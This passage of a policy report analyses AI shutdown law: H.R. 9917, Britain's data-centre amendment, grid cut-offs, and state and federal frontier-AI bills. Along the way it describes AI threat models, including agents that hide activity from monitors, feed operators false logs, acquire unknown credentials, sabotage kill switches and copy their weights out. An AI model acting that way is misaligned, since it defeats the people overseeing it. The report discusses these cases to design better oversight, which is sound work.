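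Supporters can point out that an order must be proportionate to the incident, so a deleted database could hardly justify a worldwide shutdown. They might add that a tighter list would miss unforeseen incidents. Both replies have some force, but courts would judge whether an order was proportionate only after the model had stopped. The annual updates won't help either, because they cover the definitions of companies and systems but not of an incident.

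### A switch that attackers could use

In *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), a group of lawyers and technologists object that the switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. If banks, hospitals and power companies all rely on one model, whoever can switch it off can disrupt all of them at once. An attacker might do this by stealing an employee's credentials or sending the developer a convincing forgery of a government order.

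The bill, however, leaves the shutdown mechanism in companies' hands rather than the federal government's. It requires them to keep a shutdown ability that anyone running a hosted model already has, at least in a crude form. The added risk is therefore smaller than the article's title implies, though it would grow if a company responded by replacing several separate controls with one central switch.

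Designers of a central switch must also choose what happens when it breaks. OpenAI's Control Room refuses requests if someone disables it, which is the safer design for an experiment. If a hospital's software used the same design, an attacker could stop it by damaging the switch. With the opposite design, an attacker or a misbehaving agent could damage the switch to keep the model running. Companies can reduce the danger by requiring two employees to approve a shutdown and by calling a known number to confirm an order. The bill mentions neither precaution. It does exempt the private information that companies submit from freedom of information laws, which should make it harder for attackers to learn how each switch works.

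The article opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the staff. This scenario is a good argument against running a kill switch on those servers, but not against putting one where the AI cannot reach it. Whether anyone could lawfully and physically cut off the electricity is a separate problem. The article favors rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead of a switch, but a government could require all four.

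### Customers who depend on the model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses could not keep operating after an order. The bill partly addresses this. When CISA writes its rules, it must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to move customers to a backup system or an earlier model. Developers would also have to notify users of an order as far as practicable.

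These protections are stronger in the rules than in emergency orders. An order has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but the bill does not require the Secretary to weigh the damage the shutdown itself would do. A sensible Secretary would weigh it anyway, but Congress could easily add that requirement to the provision on orders, along with a duty to let hospitals and other essential users finish what they are doing where that is safe.

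Foreign customers have a different worry. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to a Politico article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished as *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The act's name will not help them do that, but its substance might reassure allies more than the June letter did, because officials would have to find that a defined incident had occurred, and a court could review the order.

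### First step or substitute

Supporters mostly see the bill as a first step. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns about the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI, praised it but said more work is needed. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network believes it would help the industry, because customers will trust developers who can shut down their agents. If he is right, developers have a reason to build good shutdown switches even without a law, but a law would still help by binding developers who would otherwise avoid the expense.

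The press release cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. The poll is weaker evidence that voters want the Homeland Security Secretary to decide when companies must do so. The requirement's popularity also explains why some people might worry that the bill would become a substitute for regulation, because Congress could pass the popular part, claim to have dealt with dangerous AI, and leave the harder questions about testing unresolved.

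Lieu evidently does not intend this. At a conference on 1 December, he said he would release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). Congress would set broad standards, agencies would fill in the details, and states could adopt stricter rules. "Your choice is not between regulation or no regulation," he told the industry. "You're gonna get regulated." The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would also impose continuing duties on developers.

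The kill switch would work much better with such a law. One of its triggers is a model that hides its actions from the monitoring system. CISA would learn about this mainly from the company, which might not know because the model has deceived its monitoring system. Only repeated testing by people outside the company is likely to reveal the problem.

In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If that fails, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House. They elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, so he will be part of the leadership that sets the House's agenda. The delay would also give him time to rewrite the bill's definition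 of an incident.

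## Shutting down data centres: a British amendment and the American power grid

Orders under H.R. 9917 would go to the companies that run frontier models or offer them to others. Officials could instead close the data centres where the models run or cut off their electricity. In principle this would work even if the developer were abroad, unwilling to help or unaware of the problem. In spring 2026, British MPs proposed a power to close data centres. That October, a white paper from Brown University examined what would happen if American officials tried to cut off a data centre's electricity.

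### New clause 12

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's security rules for the computer networks behind essential services and extends them to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to add a shutdown power to the bill. Eleven Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs supported the amendment. The campaign group ControlAI worked on it with Sobel, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

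UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life on a large scale. The harm would only have to be reasonably likely, so the minister could act before anyone died. The AI would not have to be acting on its own, so the minister could also order a shutdown if a criminal gang used a model to attack power companies.

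Operators of data centres used for AI would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown required, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Breaking these rules would be a crime, and if the minister reasonably believed that an operator was about to break them, officials could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. The amendment's rules on preparation are more practical than those in H.R. 9917, because the American bill requires companies to have a switch but not to test it in advance. The amendment also sets a condition for restarting, which most instruments in Perez's survey lack, although it does not specify who decides whether an operator has met it.

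The drafting has serious gaps. The clause would allow ministers to create the power by regulation but not require them to, so a minister who disliked the idea could do nothing. It also covers an AI system only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or providers of essential services, can use it. TechRound reported that Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said the amendment would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But a developer would presumably keep such a system to itself at first, so the clause would not yet apply. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased.

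Sobel told the Commons that any operator who received an order could immediately ask the High Court for relief, but the amendment grants that right only when officials use their enforcement powers against a suspected offender. An operator who obeyed would therefore have fewer rights than one who resisted, and would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, which rarely leads to compensation.

### What British ministers can already do

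Sobel cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a precedent for such powers, but ministers could probably use the Act itself to close a data centre today. It lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, and existing law would be too slow or too weak. Threats to human welfare include disruption of energy, money, health services and electronic communications. The regulations can do nearly anything that an Act of Parliament could, such as banning an activity or requisitioning property, as long as they are proportionate.

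| Question | New clause 12 | Civil Contingencies Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI-related compromise of a network that poses a catastrophic risk | Threat of serious damage that existing law cannot deal with in time |
| Decider | Secretary of State | The King in Council, or a senior minister if that would take too long |
| Evidence | Reasonable grounds to believe | Decider must be satisfied that the conditions are met |
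| Speed | No waiting period | No waiting period |
| Reach | A data centre, or a widely available AI system in it | Almost anything a statute could do |
| Review | Report within seven days, then a debate; High Court in some cases | Both Houses must approve within seven days; courts can strike regulations down |
| End | No date; reopening depends on repairs | 30 days, unless the government makes new regulations |

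The older law provides a better way to end an emergency, because its regulations lapse unless Parliament votes for them. New clause 12 would require only a debate, with no vote that the government could lose. Under the older law, a government with a secure majority could still keep renewing the regulations, since the Act does not require a larger majority for each renewal, as Ackerman proposed.

However, ministers have been reluctant to use the Act's emergency powers. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, they relied on public health law and a new statute instead. The Act's planning duties fall mainly on emergency services, councils, hospitals and utilities, so a minister could have full legal authority to close a data centre without knowing whom to contact there. New clause 12 would have added little to the government's legal authority, but its equipment, secure channels and drills would have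 made that authority usable.

### The government's answer

Sobel presented the amendment on 16 June, four days after Washington's order to Anthropic. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the debate, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the bill already contained a suitable backstop. If a compromise of a regulated organisation's network threatened national security, the Secretary of State could direct the organisation, for instance, to stop using an AI model and isolate it.

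Such a direction might protect a hospital from a dangerous model, but the model would keep running for everyone else. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who supported the amendment, wanted a way to switch off the system itself. The bill also makes data centres regulated organisations, so a minister might be able to direct one to stop a model, but Narayan did not claim that. Sobel had already said he would not ask for a vote, and he accepted the offer of a meeting. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs voted on three other amendments and then passed the bill without a formal vote.

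In August, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a tougher version in the House of Lords. Their amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extends the duties from data centres to companies that provide AI systems on a large scale. Breaking those duties would carry a sentence of up to two years in prison. Clement-Jones called the amendment a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

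The Cabinet Office rejected the idea in September. It told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because people elsewhere could still develop or misuse the same models (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Since most leading developers are American, this is a good reason not to expect too much from a British switch, but a weaker reason to have none. If an AI system in a London data centre were attacking British hospitals, stopping it there would be useful whatever happened to copies in Ohio. The BBC thought the government's opposition made the proposal unlikely to become law. The government also declined to support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though it was considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

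Ministers then sought powers of their own. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) contains government proposals to let the Secretary of State order providers of essential services to stop using a particular supplier's products, or to remove or disable them. The supplier could be in another country, and the minister could require everyone involved to keep the order secret. Such an order would work quite well against a foreign AI model that had become unsafe for British hospitals or power companies. It suits Britain better than closing data centres because it applies to the customers, who are in Britain.

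On 19 October the government proposed another amendment, meant to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. It would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that did not comply, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the amendment, and cites research showing that developers already delay or withhold 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. Both concerns are fair. Still, it is significant that the government sought a continuing power of inspection six weeks after refusing an emergency shutdown power.

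### Cutting off the electricity

Data centres are built to survive power cuts. If the grid supply fails, batteries keep the servers running for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators can run for a day or more before refuelling. Cutting the grid connection therefore triggers the backup power and doesn't immediately shut down the servers.

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia, about 60 data centres that had been drawing some 1,500 megawatts switched to their own supply almost at once. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, which operators had to correct. An official who disconnected a large site without warning the grid operator could cause problems for nearby electricity users and still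 leave the AI running on backup power.

To stop the machines, someone would also have to stop the generators, either by entering the site or by persuading its operator to help. But a cooperative operator could switch off the right servers without touching the power. Cutting the grid connection is therefore most tempting when the operator refuses to cooperate, which is also when it is least likely to work. The white paper treats cutting the connection as a weak backstop at best.

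The paper considers when it might still help. In a civilisational emergency, people might quickly disregard legal obstacles. In an ordinary crime or malfunction, the system has an owner whom officials can order to act. That leaves a middle range, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable machines and nobody can stop its software. In the paper's scenario, a mid-sized firm has built an AI agent for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new login credentials under the firm's genuine billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach.

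Cutting the power is the last of the paper's six escalating responses. The final column of this table adds what each response would need beforehand.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the system | The AI hides its activity | Logs that the AI cannot alter |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about | A current list of its accounts |
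| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other companies' machines | A register of licensed copies |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | A named contact, a way to check orders, and drills |
| Cut its network connections | Network companies | One missed connection is enough | A map of every connection |
| Cut its electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power, or machines abroad | A plan for the generators |

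Colgan and colleagues name four causes that could make every earlier step fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the monitoring against its operators, or people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could bring these about deliberately by deceiving or threatening the people involved. It would therefore be badly misleading to treat them as independent and calculate that, at a one-in-ten chance each, all four would coincide only once in 10,000 cases. The scenario is invented, though parts of it have precedents. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

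Officials also have to find the machines. The British bill's thresholds for data centres start at one megawatt. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, and one or two of these servers can run a large model, so a site could run dozens of copies without reaching the threshold. Kidron has proposed letting the regulator, Ofcom, include smaller data centres whose failure would do serious damage. That would cover a small site with important customers but might miss one that rents machines to an unknown firm.

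### Asking a court

Colgan and colleagues think that if companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is a court order against them. American judges can issue a temporary order within a day, sometimes without hearing the other side, but it is difficult to know what to ask the court for.

This route has worked against criminal networks. In October 2020 a federal court in Virginia allowed Microsoft to disable servers behind Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers they had identified, then all but one of the 59 that the criminals tried to add. The court order worked because Microsoft had traced the servers before requesting it and kept watching afterwards. An AI agent might move faster than the criminals did, and the white paper concedes that a shutdown is unlikely to work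 against a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

The paper's main criticism is that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. H.R. 9917 is a partial exception because it would require developers to be able to stop their own models, but it does not cover cases where the developer has no control over the copy that has gone wrong. New clause 12 does better by including drills and secure channels, but neither measure would give officials a way to identify which data centre to call.

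### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision, which is far more precise than cutting the power. It has also shown that it will stop valuable work. After its two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August 2026, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its November account of how it manages frontier risk.

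These pauses are good evidence against the claim that a leading developer has too much to lose by stopping, but much weaker evidence that one would obey an outside order. OpenAI decided when to pause, which work to include and when the danger had passed, all from its own records. A government would mostly need to issue an order when the company disagreed with it about the danger. The pauses also came after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, when the company had strong reason to look careful.

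An outside authority would also struggle to tell whether a research job had stopped or quietly resumed. A regulator could test the halt system by picking a running job at random and watching staff halt it. The test would take an afternoon, but the regulator would need the right to enter the building outside an emergency.

### Copies and other customers

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about one terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy them in a little over 13 minutes, so it could transfer four complete copies in the hour that OpenAI allows between detecting a grave problem and pausing the work. Developers limit outgoing traffic partly for this reason, but an order to shut down the original data centre would not affect a copy that had already left.

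Copies of a model can also run in several countries. The June order worked because one American company hosted both models. If a model runs in data centres in five countries, a government that closes the ones in its own country slows the service and may shift the work abroad. Officials would need counterparts in the other four countries to accept the same evidence at the same time, and each would apply a different law.

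Open-weight models are even harder to shut down. Officials could order websites to stop distributing a dangerous model and ask cloud companies to look for it on their machines. A cloud company can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but further training changes the weights and so the fingerprint. These measures would still reduce large-scale use, because running thousands of copies takes a lot of rented hardware, but they would not stop a small group with its own servers. The useful decision about an open-weight model therefore comes before publication, while the developer has the only copy.

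A shutdown can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the AI. In a colocation data centre like the one in the Brown scenario, many companies keep their machines in the same building, and shutting it down stops them all. When the two data centres of Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London failed in a heatwave in July 2022, staff went back to paper, and some systems took weeks to recover. New clause 12 counts large-scale disruption to essential services as a catastrophic risk, so a minister who ordered a shutdown could cause the kind of harm the clause is meant to prevent. The clause does not require the minister to find out who else uses the building.

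### Would companies cooperate anyway?

Many people in the industry would say that registers and drills are unnecessary because companies would cooperate in a real emergency. A data centre manager who learned that a customer's AI was attacking hospitals would be unlikely to wait for a minister's signature. In June Anthropic cut off access within hours of receiving an order it thought was wrong, and OpenAI's pauses were voluntary.

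This is probably right about large companies that host their own models and have a lot to lose. But according to the government, Anthropic acted only once the order was binding, so the threat of penalties may be a large part of why it complied.

Cooperation is less useful when the company does not know what is happening. The firm in the Brown scenario would stop its agent, but the agent is feeding it false logs. A willing company also has to recognise a genuine order. If someone claiming to speak for the Secretary of State phoned a data centre's night manager and asked for a building to be closed, the manager ought to hesitate, because a forged order would be an effective way to attack the country's hospitals. The manager could verify the order in minutes if both sides had arranged a call-back number and a code beforehand and practised using them.

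These arrangements also go out of date. People change jobs, customers move their machines, and engineers replace the equipment that the last drill tested. A government could compile a register in a crisis, but parts of it would be wrong a year later. Someone needs a continuing duty to update it, and someone else needs a continuing right to check it. This does not amount to licensing, because an operator could meet the duty without asking permission to run anything.

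The cost is uncertain. Sobel expected it to be minimal because only a few data centres would need new equipment and some already had it. That may be true of the largest sites, but there are more of the smaller sites that could run a trained model, and a detailed register of them would be valuable to an attacker. A sensible compromise might be to require full drills only at large sites and have the rest provide just a working contact and a record of who rents the machines.

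Britain's bill already does a little of this without a kill switch. According to Hansard, Luke Myer, another Labour MP, told the Commons that regulated organisations would have to give first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. H.R. 9917 would give American companies 15 days to report.

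## American bills and state laws that impose continuing duties

Since January 2026, California law has required AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and H.R. 9917 would set the same deadline nationwide. The California law replaced a much tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Members of Congress, Anthropic and OpenAI have since proposed more demanding federal rules, but they disagree about who, if anyone, should be able to stop a release.

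### What California gave up

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model the developer controlled, but not copies other people had downloaded. Companies renting out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off customers training such models. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly outside audit. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court for one.

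Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk environment. The same day, he signed a much narrower law, which the Governor of California (2024) described as expanding the state emergency office's work on threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure.

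Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, said the law would help California monitor, evaluate and respond to critical safety incidents. SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, its audits and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to technology industry lobbying.

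SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill mainly in requiring less of companies. Newsom's stated reason for the veto does not explain this difference, because SB 53 also selects models by the computing power used to train them. A badly drawn threshold does less damage when a company has to publish a document than when it has to show that a model is safe. But California could learn of a dangerous model and have no power under SB 53 to stop its release.

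New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), groups the New York and California laws with a newer one from Illinois as the beginnings of a common national baseline.

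### California returns to the kill switch

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI assessment. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 orders the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may perform the audits that state law requires. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, an industry association, complained to legislators that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the laws as creating a framework for assessors and a registry, but they do not by themselves seem to require a developer to hire an assessor.

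Nine days later Newsom went further with an executive order. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites people who had apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security. The order tells state agencies to draft new safety rules and revives the kill switch from the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). Within a week he had appointed experts to carry out the order, including the switch, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards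 and oversight.

A governor's order can direct state agencies, but it cannot create new duties for companies unless a statute already allows them. A binding kill switch requirement may therefore need the legislature's approval again. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised an earlier Newsom order on AI for avoiding the hearings, votes and public testimony that SB 1047 went through. That criticism applies more strongly here, since the governor is reviving part of a bill he vetoed. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can withdraw the order.

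A law signed on 30 September requires companies that make synthetic genes to verify their customers and check what they ship, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The law could stop someone from obtaining part of a pathogen even if an AI model had already explained how to make one. It is the least noticed of the September measures but may do the most against this danger.

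### Four designs for a federal law

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would give the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

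After testing a model, the department would give the developer a formal report, but the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated could release the model however badly it had done. The programme would mainly gather evidence for later legislation. Within 360 days the department would recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a personal blog about security regulation, argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is already regulation in practice and would certainly grow. Such growth seems likely, and is probably what the sponsors want. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, but a draft from Senator Blackburn's office includes a similar evaluation programme.

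Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July 2026, the same day the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced. The FRONTIER Act has five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

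The FRONTIER Act imposes more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and over $50 million of revenue in the past three years, must also publish a risk framework, register with the department and hire an auditor to check each year whether it followed the framework. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion of spending and over $5 billion of revenue in the same period, must also hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation, which judges whether the framework is good enough and reports at least every six months.

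Unlike the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the FRONTIER Act lets an official stop a model. The Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definitions make this test fairly loose. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in certain kinds of incident. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", even if the harm is not. The Secretary could therefore act on a test result, which officials could not do under H.R. 9917.

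Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, publish the results, and give an independent evaluator access to their strongest models. The framework sets out several ways for a government agency to act on the findings. In one, the agency could intervene after any of four violations:

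- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- an assessment found that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to win a court case first. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act provisionally, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own judgement of a model's risk. In an accompanying essay, Dario Amodei compared the regime to aviation. The Institute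 for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the regime sharply with a proposal OpenAI had made eight days earlier.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the federal testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. The institute notes that most of what this regime needs does not yet exist, including the organisations that would carry out the assessments.

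A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead impose an outright prohibition, without a test for developers to pass or a recommendation from an evaluator.

### One failed test

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, and enough AI spending to count as very large, trains a model using 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On day 1, its staff find that the model can guide a biology student through pathogen-making steps that no public source explains, and that a simple jailbreak defeats its safeguards. The company still plans to release the model on day 30.

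Under California's current law, the public would probably learn of the problem on day 30, from the report published with the release. The attorney general could sue if the release violated the company's own published framework. But the company is allowed to rewrite the framework, and then has 30 days to publish its reasons.

Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department would find out when it tested the model itself. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the test and does not clearly require the developer to wait for the result. The developer could probably release the model on day 30 as planned if it had supplied everything the department asked for. If it had refused the department's requests, the minimum fine would be less than 2 per cent of its daily revenue, though the bill sets no maximum.

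The FRONTIER Act does not treat a failed test as an incident, so the 72-hour deadline for incidents would not apply. The company must send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, but the next summary could come too late. The verifier has a right of access to records and staff, but has to ask for it. If it looks in time and finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The table assumes that the verifier reaches this conclusion on day 10, that the Secretary acts four days later without giving notice first, and that everyone then uses all the time the bill allows.

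| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Company finds the problem |
| 10 | Verifier concludes that the risk is imminent |
| 13 | Deadline for telling the Secretary |
| 14 | Provisional order takes effect |
| 24 | Company's deadline for requesting a hearing |
| 54 | Secretary's deadline for deciding the case |
| 59 | Provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it |
| 149 | Final order lapses unless renewed |

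The order would stop the release two weeks before it was due. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the order until the Secretary made it final, perhaps on day 59. The June controls on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of that length would have ended before any court could consider whether the evidence justified it. The Secretary would have to give the company the evidence before the hearing, which Anthropic says did not happen in June. The order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to do so. These terms give the company a much clearer way to get an order lifted than H.R. 9917 does. A final order can still continue indefinitely, because the Secretary may renew it every 90 days on a new finding without anyone else's approval.

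Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator might discover the problem before release, and a published review would then alert the agency. But the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", so an agency that learned of the failed test on day 10 might have to wait until day 30 to object to the model's danger, unless the company had also missed a required evaluation or was already using the model internally. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes plain that the agency is meant to have the power to block dangerous releases, so this looks like a drafting gap that Congress could close by adding models the developer plans to release. The framework does not specify a number of days for a provisional measure.

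Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would run its own tests before day 30. If the tests were good enough, it would find the same weakness and recommend stronger safeguards. The company could still release the model if it published the finding and its response. Publication would put heavy pressure on the company, but it might also help attackers find the weakness.

| Design | Who learns before release | Who can stop the release | How soon |
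|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Possibly nobody outside the company | Nobody directly | No such power |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department, if its test is finished | Nobody, once the company takes part | No such power |
| FRONTIER Act | The verifier, if it asks | Commerce Secretary | Once the company receives an order |
| Anthropic's framework | The evaluator, if it reviews the model in time | An agency, usually through a court | Not specified |
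| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI | Only the company | Whenever it chooses |

In two of these designs, the government tests models itself but cannot stop one, and the two that let it stop a model mostly rely on a private assessor to notice the problem. Congress could avoid both weaknesses by requiring a federal test before release, as OpenAI proposes, and letting the result support an order like the FRONTIER Act's.

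### The argument for a licence

None of the four creates a full licensing system for models. The FRONTIER Act licenses verifiers, but large developers only have to register before they can operate, which involves identifying their owners, supplying contacts and paying a fee.

Licensing was more popular in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, the best-known academic statement of the idea. The paper argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. It recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way of enforcing compliance, for which licensing was one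 option. OpenAI's 2026 proposal is therefore weaker on licensing than Altman's 2023 recommendation.

The main attraction of a licence is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. The model stays unreleased until the developer can show that it is safe enough, whereas under an emergency power it keeps running until officials can show that it is dangerous. In the hypothetical, the company would need permission by day 30, and an official who still had doubts could withhold it. The FAA's reluctance to ground the 737 MAX suggests how much the burden of proof matters. A licence would also let a regulator stop an open-weight model before anyone can download it, and get to know the company before a crisis.

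### Large companies and the rules they propose

Critics of licensing worry most that it would protect the leading companies. An audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company, so it burdens small companies more. If the yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act cost $5 million, it would add 1.5 per cent to the AI spending of a developer that barely counts as large, which is about $333 million a year. It would add 0.15 per cent for one that barely counts as very large. An extra 1.5 per cent is unlikely to decide whether a company with that much money enters the market, so the thresholds answer much of the objection for audits. They would answer less of it for a full licence, because waiting six months for permission could ruin a newcomer while an established company kept earning money from its earlier models.

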